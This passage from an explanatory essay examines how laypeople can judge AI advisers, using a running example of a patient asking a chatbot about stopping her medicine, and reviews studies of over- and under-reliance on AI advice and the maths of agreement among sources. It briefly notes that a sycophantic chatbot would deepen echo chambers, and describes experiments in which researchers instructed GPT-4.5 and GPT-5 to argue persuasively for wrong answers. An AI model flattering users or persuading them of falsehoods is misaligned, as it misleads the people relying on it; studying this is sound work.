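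A layperson also needs a track record that belongs to the adviser she is consulting now. Doctors change gradually, so one who was competent in March is very likely competent in April, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name. Suppose an update raises the chatbot's accuracy on common questions from 98% to 99% and lowers it on rare ones from 68% to 60%. The overall score rises from 95% to 95.1%, so the developer can truthfully announce an improvement, even though the chatbot now gets 40% of rare questions wrong, up from 32%.

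Marchal and colleagues propose digital credentials that would identify a system's developer, model version and main training data, as well as public logs of significant updates. With these, the patient or her pharmacist could check whether the published results apply to the version that gave the advice. They would still need someone to test the new version on questions like hers.

### Who certifies the certifiers?

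Suppose the patient trusts the chatbot because an auditor has approved it. She now needs a reason to trust the auditor. If her reason is that a medical college recognises the auditor's work, she needs a reason to trust the college. Levy objects that appeals to certifiers raise the same question of trust about each certifier. People who disagree about which experts to believe will probably also disagree about who is qualified to rate them.

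Goldman's answer is to base the chain on track records that laypeople can verify. Once an expert has proved herself in a way that anyone can see, laypeople can reasonably expect the people she trains to have similar knowledge, and can give weight to her judgement of other experts. A patient does not need to verify every doctor, as long as the profession's standing rests at some point on results that outsiders can recognise.

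Whether there is such an anchor depends on the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes fields in which only experts can recognise other experts. He calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another field that offers one. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics is not an island either. Most people cannot judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors run.

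Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and aesthetics. Medicine as a whole is not an island, because anyone can see the effects of some treatments. But the patient might ask the chatbot whether it would be selfish to stop a medicine that makes her tired but keeps her well enough to look after her children. No test of the chatbot's competence on that question would satisfy everyone, because people with different moral views would choose different examiners.

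Nguyen accepts that advice in these fields can still be useful. Someone with reasonable judgement can notice when an adviser keeps raising considerations that she had missed and that she finds convincing on reflection. But someone with poor judgement will tend to choose advisers who share her faults, and their advice will reinforce those faults. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. A sycophantic chatbot would make the trap easier to fall into, because the user would not have to look for an adviser who agrees with her.

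Levy is also more pessimistic than Goldman about fields that are not islands. He argues that laypeople lack the expertise to apply any of the five sources of evidence properly. If a track record were easy to read, people would already have used it to settle the dispute, so in most disputes that persist, the record is itself in question. He accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but he thinks the criteria only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones. This works well only when their existing trust is well placed.

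This is persuasive about long public controversies such as climate change, but the patient's problem is usually easier. She only has to find someone who knows what pharmacologists agree on, not settle a dispute among them. If she has good reason to trust her pharmacist, and the pharmacist has checked the chatbot's answers about her type of medicine, she benefits from extending her trust to those answers.

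A layperson who trusts an AI because of its test score is also trusting the human experts behind that score. Before testers can report that a chatbot is right 95% of the time, someone has to decide which answers are right, usually doctors if the questions are medical. The score then measures how often the chatbot agrees with those doctors. If the chatbot came to know more than they did, some of its best answers would be marked wrong. Marchal and colleagues suggest that evaluators would then have to assess its reasoning, for example whether it is consistent and testable, but a patient could not judge that herself either.

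Results in patients would be a firmer basis, because whether people stay well after stopping a medicine does not depend on what any doctor believes. But one patient's experience shows very little, so someone would have to follow many people who took the chatbot's advice and compare them with people who did not, and the patient would have to trust whoever made the comparison.

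## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

People may trust an AI more or less than it deserves. Psychologists and economists usually study how much people trust advice with an experiment in which a person answers a question, sees advice from someone or something else, and then answers again. Researchers call this the judge-advisor design, because the person who receives the advice makes the final decision. The first answer shows whether someone who ends up agreeing with a chatbot already agreed before seeing its advice.

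### What the experiments measure

When a question has two possible answers, researchers usually measure over-reliance by the share of wrong advice people accept and under-reliance by the share of right advice they reject. Both shares depend on which cases are included. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong answer to 100 people, 30 of whom had already chosen it, and 40 of the other 70 switch to it. The share who accept the wrong advice is 70% if everyone is counted, but 57% if only those who first chose the right answer are counted.

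When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the patient guesses that she should come off her medicine over six weeks. The chatbot says two, and she settles on three. She has moved three of the four weeks towards the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice matches her first answer, and it does not measure how good the advice was.

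### Bad outcomes and bad policies

Following a good adviser every time can be sensible, even though experimenters count each wrong answer accepted as over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will both be right on 630 and both wrong on 30. They will disagree on the other 340, and the AI will be right on 270 of those. The table shows the results of different ways of handling the disagreements.

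| When they disagree, the user | Wrong advice accepted (of 70) | Right advice rejected (of 270) | Final answers right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always follows the AI | 70 | 0 | 900 |
| tosses a coin | 35 | 135 | 800 |
| never follows the AI | 0 | 270 | 700 |
| overrules the AI 100 times, rightly in 60 | 10 | 40 | 920 |
| always knows who is right | 0 | 0 | 970 |

The user who always follows the AI has the worst score for over-reliance. If she tossed a coin instead, she would halve that score but lose 100 right answers.

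The coin-tosser gets 100 fewer answers right than she would by always following the AI, which is the best fixed rule, because she relies on it too little. Always following it would still leave 70 wrong answers, which she could avoid only by learning to recognise the AI's errors. Advising her to trust the AI less would not help her avoid these unless she also knew when to distrust it.

Whether a policy is sensible also depends on what the user could have known and on what is at stake. If researchers secretly choose questions that an AI gets wrong, people who follow it will do badly, even though they may have had good reason to expect it to be right. And if wrongly stopping the medicine would harm the patient 20 times as much as rightly stopping it would help her, she should not stop just because an adviser who is right 90% of the time tells her to.

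### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable. In their first experiment, 123 American students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with "an advisor". This was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

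The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about, and it was right for about half of the students.

Students adopted the AI's answer in 95% of these final conversations if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that students would have switched 40% of the time anyway, assuming that a student with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time and a fully confident one never would. By that estimate, the AI still had some influence after getting all four earlier answers wrong. Students had noticed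 those errors, since they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but many still followed its advice.

A second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody learned the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference. Students adopted its final answer in 90% of cases if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

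In the first two experiments, students were nearly guessing on the final question, so they had little to lose by switching answers. The third experiment was a harder test. For each of 420 students, Jones and colleagues picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students got a one-line hint from an "AI assistant" instead of a conversation. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

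| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The difference between 48% and 38% shows that students without feedback could not tell a good adviser from a bad one. It could easily be chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser. With feedback, students were much less likely to follow the adviser that had always been wrong. The researchers report that it did no better than chance on the final question, but chance there was about 3%, and a rate of 21% in a group of about 50 looks more like a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

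In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students had an adviser that was right the first four times. When it then made a mistake, 67% of those who had received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Confirmation of the adviser's good record apparently made people more willing to follow it, which complicates the paper's conclusion that trust in AI advisers starts high and people mostly lose it rather than gain it. Following an adviser with that record was arguably reasonable, even though it led to a wrong answer.

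Students who received no feedback also had some reason to trust the adviser if they had found such systems reliable before. They knew only that it "may not always be correct", and GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when nobody told it to mislead. Following the advice is harder to defend when students had seen four errors in a row, though in the first experiment they had little confidence in the answers they gave up.

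In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Students often resisted false claims on questions they felt sure about, but without feedback, those who had resisted several trusted the adviser no less afterwards. If the patient catches the chatbot in a mistake about something she knows well, she may reject that answer and still believe the next one about her medicine.

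In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with its successor GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers. The participants were 386 American adults, some of whom played the adviser. Participants agreed with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people when it had been right every time before, and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers were ordinary participants defending answers the researchers had assigned to them, so their explanations may have been too weak to benefit from a good record, and a doctor would probably have persuaded more people.

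### Answering when one could say "I don't know"

In those experiments everyone had to choose an answer. Outside the laboratory people can also decline to judge, as Hardwig recommends for a layperson who cannot rank two disagreeing experts. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI changes how often people decline.

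Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text would probably invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. The experiments compared people with and without access to the AI, because participants did not give an answer before seeing the advice.

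In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% without the AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, like the AI summaries above search results, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

People with access to AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. In the second experiment, their rate of correct answers was 10%, compared with 28% for people on their own. Yet their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

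Financial incentives reduced reliance on the AI somewhat. In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. Those who had the AI consulted it less (in the third experiment, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%). They also declined more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% among people who had the same incentive and no AI.

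Sensible delegation to a reliable tool might still explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the advice was usually wrong. Delegating would be sensible if the participants had good reason to expect right answers, and nobody had told them that these were trick questions. Three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all got the hardest question wrong but often answered the others correctly. A person used to such a model might reasonably have trusted its advice.

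Since a right answer won ten cents and a wrong one lost ten cents, answering made money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI reported confidence of about 74 out of 100, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but they overestimated their chances. People without the AI reported an average of about 38 when money was at stake, yet declined only 21% of the questions. If their ratings reflect how likely they thought they were to be right, they also guessed too often.

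The experiments are still good evidence that a fluent answer removes people's sense that they don't know something, which would otherwise have warned them. Someone who cannot remember the colour of a uniform knows that she cannot, but once the chatbot names a colour, she no longer feels that she doesn't know. Likewise, the patient might have called her doctor because she didn't know how to stop her medicine, and the chatbot's schedule removes that reason to call.

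### Moral advice

Some questions have no agreed right answer, so researchers cannot count how much of the advice on them is wrong, but they can still ask whether people follow it for good reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

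In their first study, 189 British adults received advice on six such dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all of it, but some participants read that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who saw advice to act selfishly gave more selfish answers than those who saw advice to act generously. The label made no detectable difference to the advice's influence, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

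In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a system called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again with its advice in front of them. For half of them, AdviceAI gave absurd answers during the tryout. It told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the absurd version at −33 and the sensible version at 38. But both versions then gave the same ordinary advice about the dilemma, and people's answers changed by similar amounts, about 18 points on average on a 100-point scale.

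The third study, with 663 people, suggests that good arguments had little to do with whether people followed the advice. Everyone received the selfish recommendation, with plausible reasons, no reasons (the text just described the dilemma again) or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops can become sentient. Plausible reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Ridiculous reasons backfired, moving answers about seven points in the generous direction. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to each piece of advice so long as it "seems good enough".

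That fits the results, but the study is weaker evidence for deference than it looks. An extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell the laptop online, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices, so readers could think of that reason themselves. The study also had no group that answered twice without seeing advice, so we can't tell how much people change their minds just from a second reading.

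The second study is more relevant to the patient because a dangerous schedule for her medicine might look normal. Participants had seen AdviceAI give nonsense minutes earlier, but this did not protect them when its next answer looked normal.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Under-reliance gets less attention, partly because it is harder to see. If the chatbot warns the patient not to stop suddenly, and she stops anyway and becomes ill, few people will call it a failure to trust AI. In the example of the 1,000 questions, though, the user missed 200 right answers by never following the AI.

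The third experiment by Jones and colleagues gave students one-line hints. On the first four questions, students without feedback who disagreed with a hint accepted it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% of the time when it was wrong. In conversation, students accepted 81% of the right advice that contradicted them and 48% of the wrong advice.

Conversation increased over-reliance, but if right and wrong advice had been equally common, students would have ended up correct on about 66% of these disagreements after a conversation and 46% after a hint. Conversation made people more willing to change their minds, especially when they were wrong. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than falsehood for people who were 90% confident in their first answers, but only about one point more persuasive for people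 who were 50% confident, as laypeople usually are.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured reliance on a scale instead of counting switches. They showed 87 students at the University of Osaka 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an early language model and some by both. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or a fellow student, and then revised their own. They earned money for accuracy.

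The average weight of advice was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students, yet the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. Scored as 100 minus the distance from the truth, ChatGPT's advice averaged 72.1, the fellow students' advice 71.9, and the participants' own first estimates about 71.

When two estimates are about equally accurate, a value near the middle is usually best. By that rough standard, the students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight, or about the right amount, and gave each other far too little. A review of many such experiments by Bailey and colleagues, cited by Fu and Hanaki, found that people on average give advice substantially less weight than their own opinion. So it may be wrong to treat people's trust in other people as the right level and any extra trust in AI as excessive.

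In further sessions in 2025, students gave linguistics experts' advice a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's 0.51. The experts' advice was slightly less accurate (69.2, against 72.2 for ChatGPT), but they were not paid for accuracy, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them. The students could not see these scores, so they had to rely on what they expected of an expert or a chatbot, as laypeople usually do.

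Older research also found people too reluctant to use machines. Fu and Hanaki's literature review cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people relied less on an algorithm than on human judgement ("algorithm aversion"), and Logg and colleagues (2019), who found the opposite. Later studies found more aversion in tasks that people considered subjective. Most of this research concerned programs that produced a forecast or a score, and people may be less reluctant to rely on a chatbot that explains its advice and answers objections.

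### From short tasks to real decisions

These experiments measure how often people follow AI advice when it is wrong, not how often AI advice misleads them overall. If a chatbot is wrong on 5% of a person's questions and she accepts 80% of its wrong answers, it misleads her on 4% of her questions. Jones and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the AI wrong far more often than 5% of the time so that they would have enough errors to study.

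The experiments probably overstate how much people trust AI advice when the outcome matters to them. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers and excluded anyone who admitted looking something up. Changing an answer about the physics of a helium balloon has no real consequences, whereas the patient has to decide whether to take the tablet. Even ten-cent stakes made people consult the AI less. The patient can also phone a pharmacist, though KFF's figures suggest that many people in her position never consult a professional.

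Other differences suggest that real users follow wrong advice more often than participants in experiments do. People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, and in every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people with less confidence in their own answer were easier to persuade. Chatbot users also seldom learn the correct answer minutes later, as the students with feedback did. A real user may also have had years of good help from the same chatbot with recipes and letters, which five short conversations in one sitting cannot reproduce.

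The evidence is firmer on what changes people's reliance on AI than on how much they rely on it. Feedback reduced trust in a bad adviser in two separate groups of students. Online adults in the fourth experiment also followed the AI less when feedback showed that it had been wrong half the time. The percentages varied widely with the task. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of students who were unsure of their answer and 48% of those who were confident and right. We cannot use either figure to predict how a patient will respond to AI advice about her medicine.

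## How much does agreement between sources prove?

Suppose the patient's chatbot says she can safely stop her medicine over two weeks, and a second source agrees. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how accurate the two sources are and how likely the second was to agree even if the chatbot was wrong.

### Multiplying the odds

The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of four in five, or 80%. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the chance of getting that evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

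Before asking anyone, the patient thinks stopping is as likely to be safe as dangerous, so her odds are 1 to 1. The chatbot is right 80% of the time in either case, so it would call stopping safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. An answer of "safe" therefore multiplies her odds by 80/20, or 4, which makes them 4 to 1 that stopping is safe.

If an independent second source that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the chatbot, its agreement multiplies the odds that the chatbot is right by 4 again, to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A source that copies the chatbot will agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 100/100, or 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

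Many sources are only partly independent of the chatbot. One might copy the chatbot half the time and otherwise judge for itself. When the chatbot is right, this source agrees 90% of the time (50% by copying and 40% by reaching the right answer independently). When the chatbot is wrong, it agrees 60% of the time (50% by copying and 10% by making the same mistake independently). Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the chatbot is right by 90/60, or 1.5. Another source might read the chatbot's answer and look for mistakes, accepting every right answer and catching half of the wrong ones.

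| Second source | Agrees if the chatbot is right | Agrees if the chatbot is wrong | Odds after it agrees | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the chatbot | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Copies half the time | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Catches half of the errors | 100% | 50% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |

If the source that copies half the time disagrees with the chatbot, the patient knows it did not copy this time. Its disagreement therefore counts as much as an independent source's would and brings her odds back to 1 to 1. She should give more weight to this source when it disagrees with the chatbot than when it agrees.

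The starting odds matter too. If the patient knew that only one in ten medicines like hers is safe to stop this quickly, she would start at odds of 1 to 9. One source would raise the odds to 4 to 9 (31%), and a second, independent one would raise them to 16 to 9 (64%), which is far too low to act on.

### Can a dependent opinion still count?

Goldman uses the same calculation against the idea that a layperson should side with the larger number of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Because the followers always give the same answers as the guru, they are exactly as reliable, but someone who already knows the guru's view learns nothing more from theirs.

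A follower's agreement can be worthless as evidence even if he does not repeat everything he is told. Goldman calls a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of someone else if he is just as likely to share that person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. A friend who passes on 40% of the chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 40/40, or 1, so his agreement adds nothing. For it to add anything, he must be more likely to agree when the chatbot is right. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The friend might reach his view by a separate route, such as a different experiment. He might also start from the chatbot's reasons, look for objections it missed, and agree only after answering them.

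A few independent sources can therefore outweigh many that copied a single source. If 20 sources call stopping safe but 19 of them copied the first, together they provide odds of only 4 to 1 in favour. Two independent sources that call it dangerous provide odds of 16 to 1 against, so the patient should put the odds that stopping is dangerous at 4 to 1. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

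The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. A layperson who knows this cannot simply assume that experts are independent.

Coady disputes Goldman's principle, objecting that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is hard to fault when someone is known to copy blindly, but people who rely on others often do so with some care. Jennifer Lackey bases a broader challenge on this point. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out Lackey's argument and replies to it.

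Lackey distinguishes autonomous from non-autonomous dependence on a source. Someone who depends on a source autonomously considers whether it is reliable, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares what it says with what she already believes. Lackey argues that an opinion formed this way can add support even though it depends on another opinion. She agrees that someone who merely parrots a source adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality, which means he is not the equal of the person he copies. She therefore sees no need for a further rule that dependent opinions do not count.

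Barnett tests this with the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at her classmates' papers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but Chad copied his from Beth. If Chad checked the answer and would have caught half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement adds some evidence that she is right, as Lackey says (the third row of the table above). If he would have copied Beth's answer whatever his check showed, his agreement adds no evidence.

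Chad might instead have satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic and then copied her without checking. Barnett accepts that this gives the cheating student another reason to trust Beth, but he points out that the reason is Chad's good opinion of her, which would count just as much if Chad had missed the exam. Similarly, if a pharmacist has already vouched for the patient's chatbot, repeating what it said about her medicine gives her no further reason to trust it.

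Barnett and Lackey mostly agree so far about which opinions count, but his best counterexample to her view involves people who are neither irrational nor copying anyone. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Dawn judges by how the chicken moves its head, which is also right 90% of the time. If Dawn says a chicken is female and everyone else says it is male, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely. Even if each of the millions discovered the method alone, they were certain to agree with one another, so their opinions together count as one.

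This case seems to prove that agreement can be worthless even when nobody has copied or been careless. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. But his own example shows that this test misses some worthless opinions. Chad, a student, copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, yet he adds nothing to Beth's answer. Barnett attributes this to a mixture of dependence and unreliability. Goldman's test covers the example more directly, because Chad is equally likely to match Beth whether she is right or wrong.

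Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective, both of which people call independence. He argues that both are valuable because they make a group less likely to agree on something false. The millions who watch the strut decide autonomously but share a perspective.

Agreement can be even stronger evidence when sources have different perspectives than when their errors are independent. Suppose a pharmacist and a neurologist each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but their strengths differ so much that they never get the same question wrong. They are both right on 600 questions and disagree on the other 400, so whenever they agree, they are right. Perfectly complementary advisers are unrealistic, as Barnett says of a similar example, but partly complementary ones are realistic. The patient would do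 well to choose a second source that is strong where the chatbot is likely to be weak.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

With more than two sources, one can take a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem about such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the voters are independent and competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong. In the simplest version, they are also equally accurate. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

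If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 13 is right 94% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 13 is right 23% of the time, and adding more advisers lowers that further.

Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough group is almost infallible is hard to believe. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List trace the problem to the assumption that jurors vote independently. The votes would be independent if nothing connected them except the fact of guilt or innocence. In a courtroom, however, the jurors all see the same evidence. If it is misleading, it can mislead all of them, and adding jurors does not add evidence.

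Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the jury theorem's two main assumptions, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. For example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 medical questions are ordinary and the other 200 are misleading because the standard leaflet is wrong. Each adviser is right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the misleading ones, or 80% overall. The advisers seem competent, but they are not independent, because they tend to fail on the same 200 questions. We could make them independent by considering each kind of question separately, but then they would not be competent on the misleading questions, where they are wrong more often than right.

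In this example, a majority of three advisers is right about 85% of the time, and so is a majority of 13. A panel of thousands would get almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it would be right about 80% of the time, about as often as a single adviser.

### How many sources are there really?

When advisers give numbers, such as how many weeks the patient should take to come off her medicine, she can average their estimates. Some advisers guess too high and others too low, so averaging partly cancels out their errors, but it does not remove any error they share.

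Error correlation, written r, measures how far the advisers' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the advisers miss by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose that there are n equally accurate advisers, each pair of them has the same correlation r, and none is biased towards high or low estimates overall. The average squared error of their mean is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one adviser. For m independent advisers it would be 1/m times that of one. Setting these equal shows how many independent advisers the group is worth:

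effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r but never passes it.

| Number of advisers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | none | 10 | 4 | 2 |

If a single adviser typically misses by two weeks, the average of 100 independent advisers misses by about a day and a half. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average misses by about a week, and adding more advisers can't reduce the error below that. The patient would gain more from one adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' than from another 100 like the first.

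The formula can make a group look better than it is. If every adviser always recommends a schedule that is a week too short, a correlation calculated from how their errors vary will not reveal the bias, and averaging their recommendations will not remove it.

The formula also does not apply exactly to votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example of three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Their answers have a correlation of about 0.52, yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy. The outcome of a vote depends on the whole pattern of errors, which can differ between panels with the same correlation.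 An effective number still gives a useful sense of scale. In an audit cited by Sasahara and colleagues, for example, nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Why good panels look divided

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that the majority will be right, but a person who consults several advisers also sees how they voted. Sasahara and colleagues study how she should expect the votes to split. They call dissent visible if each side has at least two votes, since a single dissenting vote could be one adviser's slip.

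Even an ideal panel usually looks divided. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, and a coin toss settles any tie, their majority is right 94% of the time. But at least two of them dissent about 95% of the time. If the patient took such a split to mean that the experts don't know, she would discard a lot of good advice.

She should still look at how close the vote was, because after an 8 to 6 split the majority is right only 85% of the time. In the odds method, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 70/30, and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so six votes on each side cancel out. The remaining two votes give odds of 49 to 9. A split of 8 to 6, or even 51 to 49, is therefore exactly as convincing as two advisers who agree and nobody who disagrees.

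The majority's chance of being right rises quickly with its margin. It is about 97% after a 9 to 5 split and more than 99% after a 10 to 4 split, the most common result for this panel. An 8 to 6 split occurs on about 15% of questions and a tie on about 6%.

Sasahara and colleagues also compare how quickly a correct majority and visible dissent become nearly certain as a panel grows. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to be visibly divided than to have a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and with six if each is right 60% of the time. It never happens at 80% or above, though 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time will still look divided on 61% of questions. The threshold should not affect how much the patient trusts a panel, because a divided panel can still be right.

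The 94% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every question is equally hard. Suppose the 14 advisers are right 89% of the time on half the questions and 51% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority will be right only about 76% of the time.

They recommend that a system that consults several AI advisers tell users how much disagreement to expect and still show them the margin. If a minority answer warns of a serious danger, the system should keep the warning visible even when it presents one combined answer. That seems sensible for the patient, who would want to know that three of 14 advisers warned that stopping could cause seizures. They leave it to experiments to test whether such explanations would help people.

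### When too much agreement is suspicious

If independent advisers often disagree, a panel that never does may not be independent. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time but whose errors were strongly correlated. These panels were visibly divided on 63% of questions, compared with 95% for independent panels, and unanimously wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million. The patient could not have told these unanimous errors from unanimous right answers.

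Unanimity can lower the probability that a claim is true. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show this with police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They assume that half of suspects are guilty and that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

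Three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, its highest point. Ten independent witnesses would almost never all pick a guilty suspect from a fair line-up, because each would miss him nearly half the time. When all ten do pick him, the most likely explanation is that the line-up was biased, and the probability of guilt falls below 60%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

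The same can happen with the patient's sources. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that they have all relied on a faulty leaflet that calls stopping safe whether or not it is. If two sources say that stopping is safe, the probability that it is safe is 93%. That probability rises to 97% with four sources, then falls to 92% with ten and 68% with 20. If the sources could not share a fault, agreement among ten would make her almost certain that stopping is safe.

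A dissenting answer can then be reassuring. If 19 of the 20 sources call stopping safe and one calls it dangerous, the leaflet cannot have determined every answer, and the patient can be nearly certain that stopping is safe. The difference between 19 and 20 sources agreeing would be smaller if the fault usually but not always produced agreement. Gunn and colleagues find a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant whom all of them had found guilty. Their model supports the rule, although they note that judges who talk to one another are not fully independent.

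People need not distrust every unanimous answer, because the paradox arises only when a fault could push sources towards one answer regardless of the truth and unanimity would be surprising without that fault. If each of the patient's 20 sources were right 99% of the time, she would expect them usually to agree, and their agreement would leave her about 99% confident in the answer despite the same 1% chance of a faulty leaflet. Complete agreement about whether paracetamol lowers a fever is therefore no cause for concern, but competent advisers would often differ on how fast to stop an unusual combination of medicines, so if they all agree, that is a reason to ask where they got the answer.

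## Whose verdict should prevail when the AI and another judge disagree?

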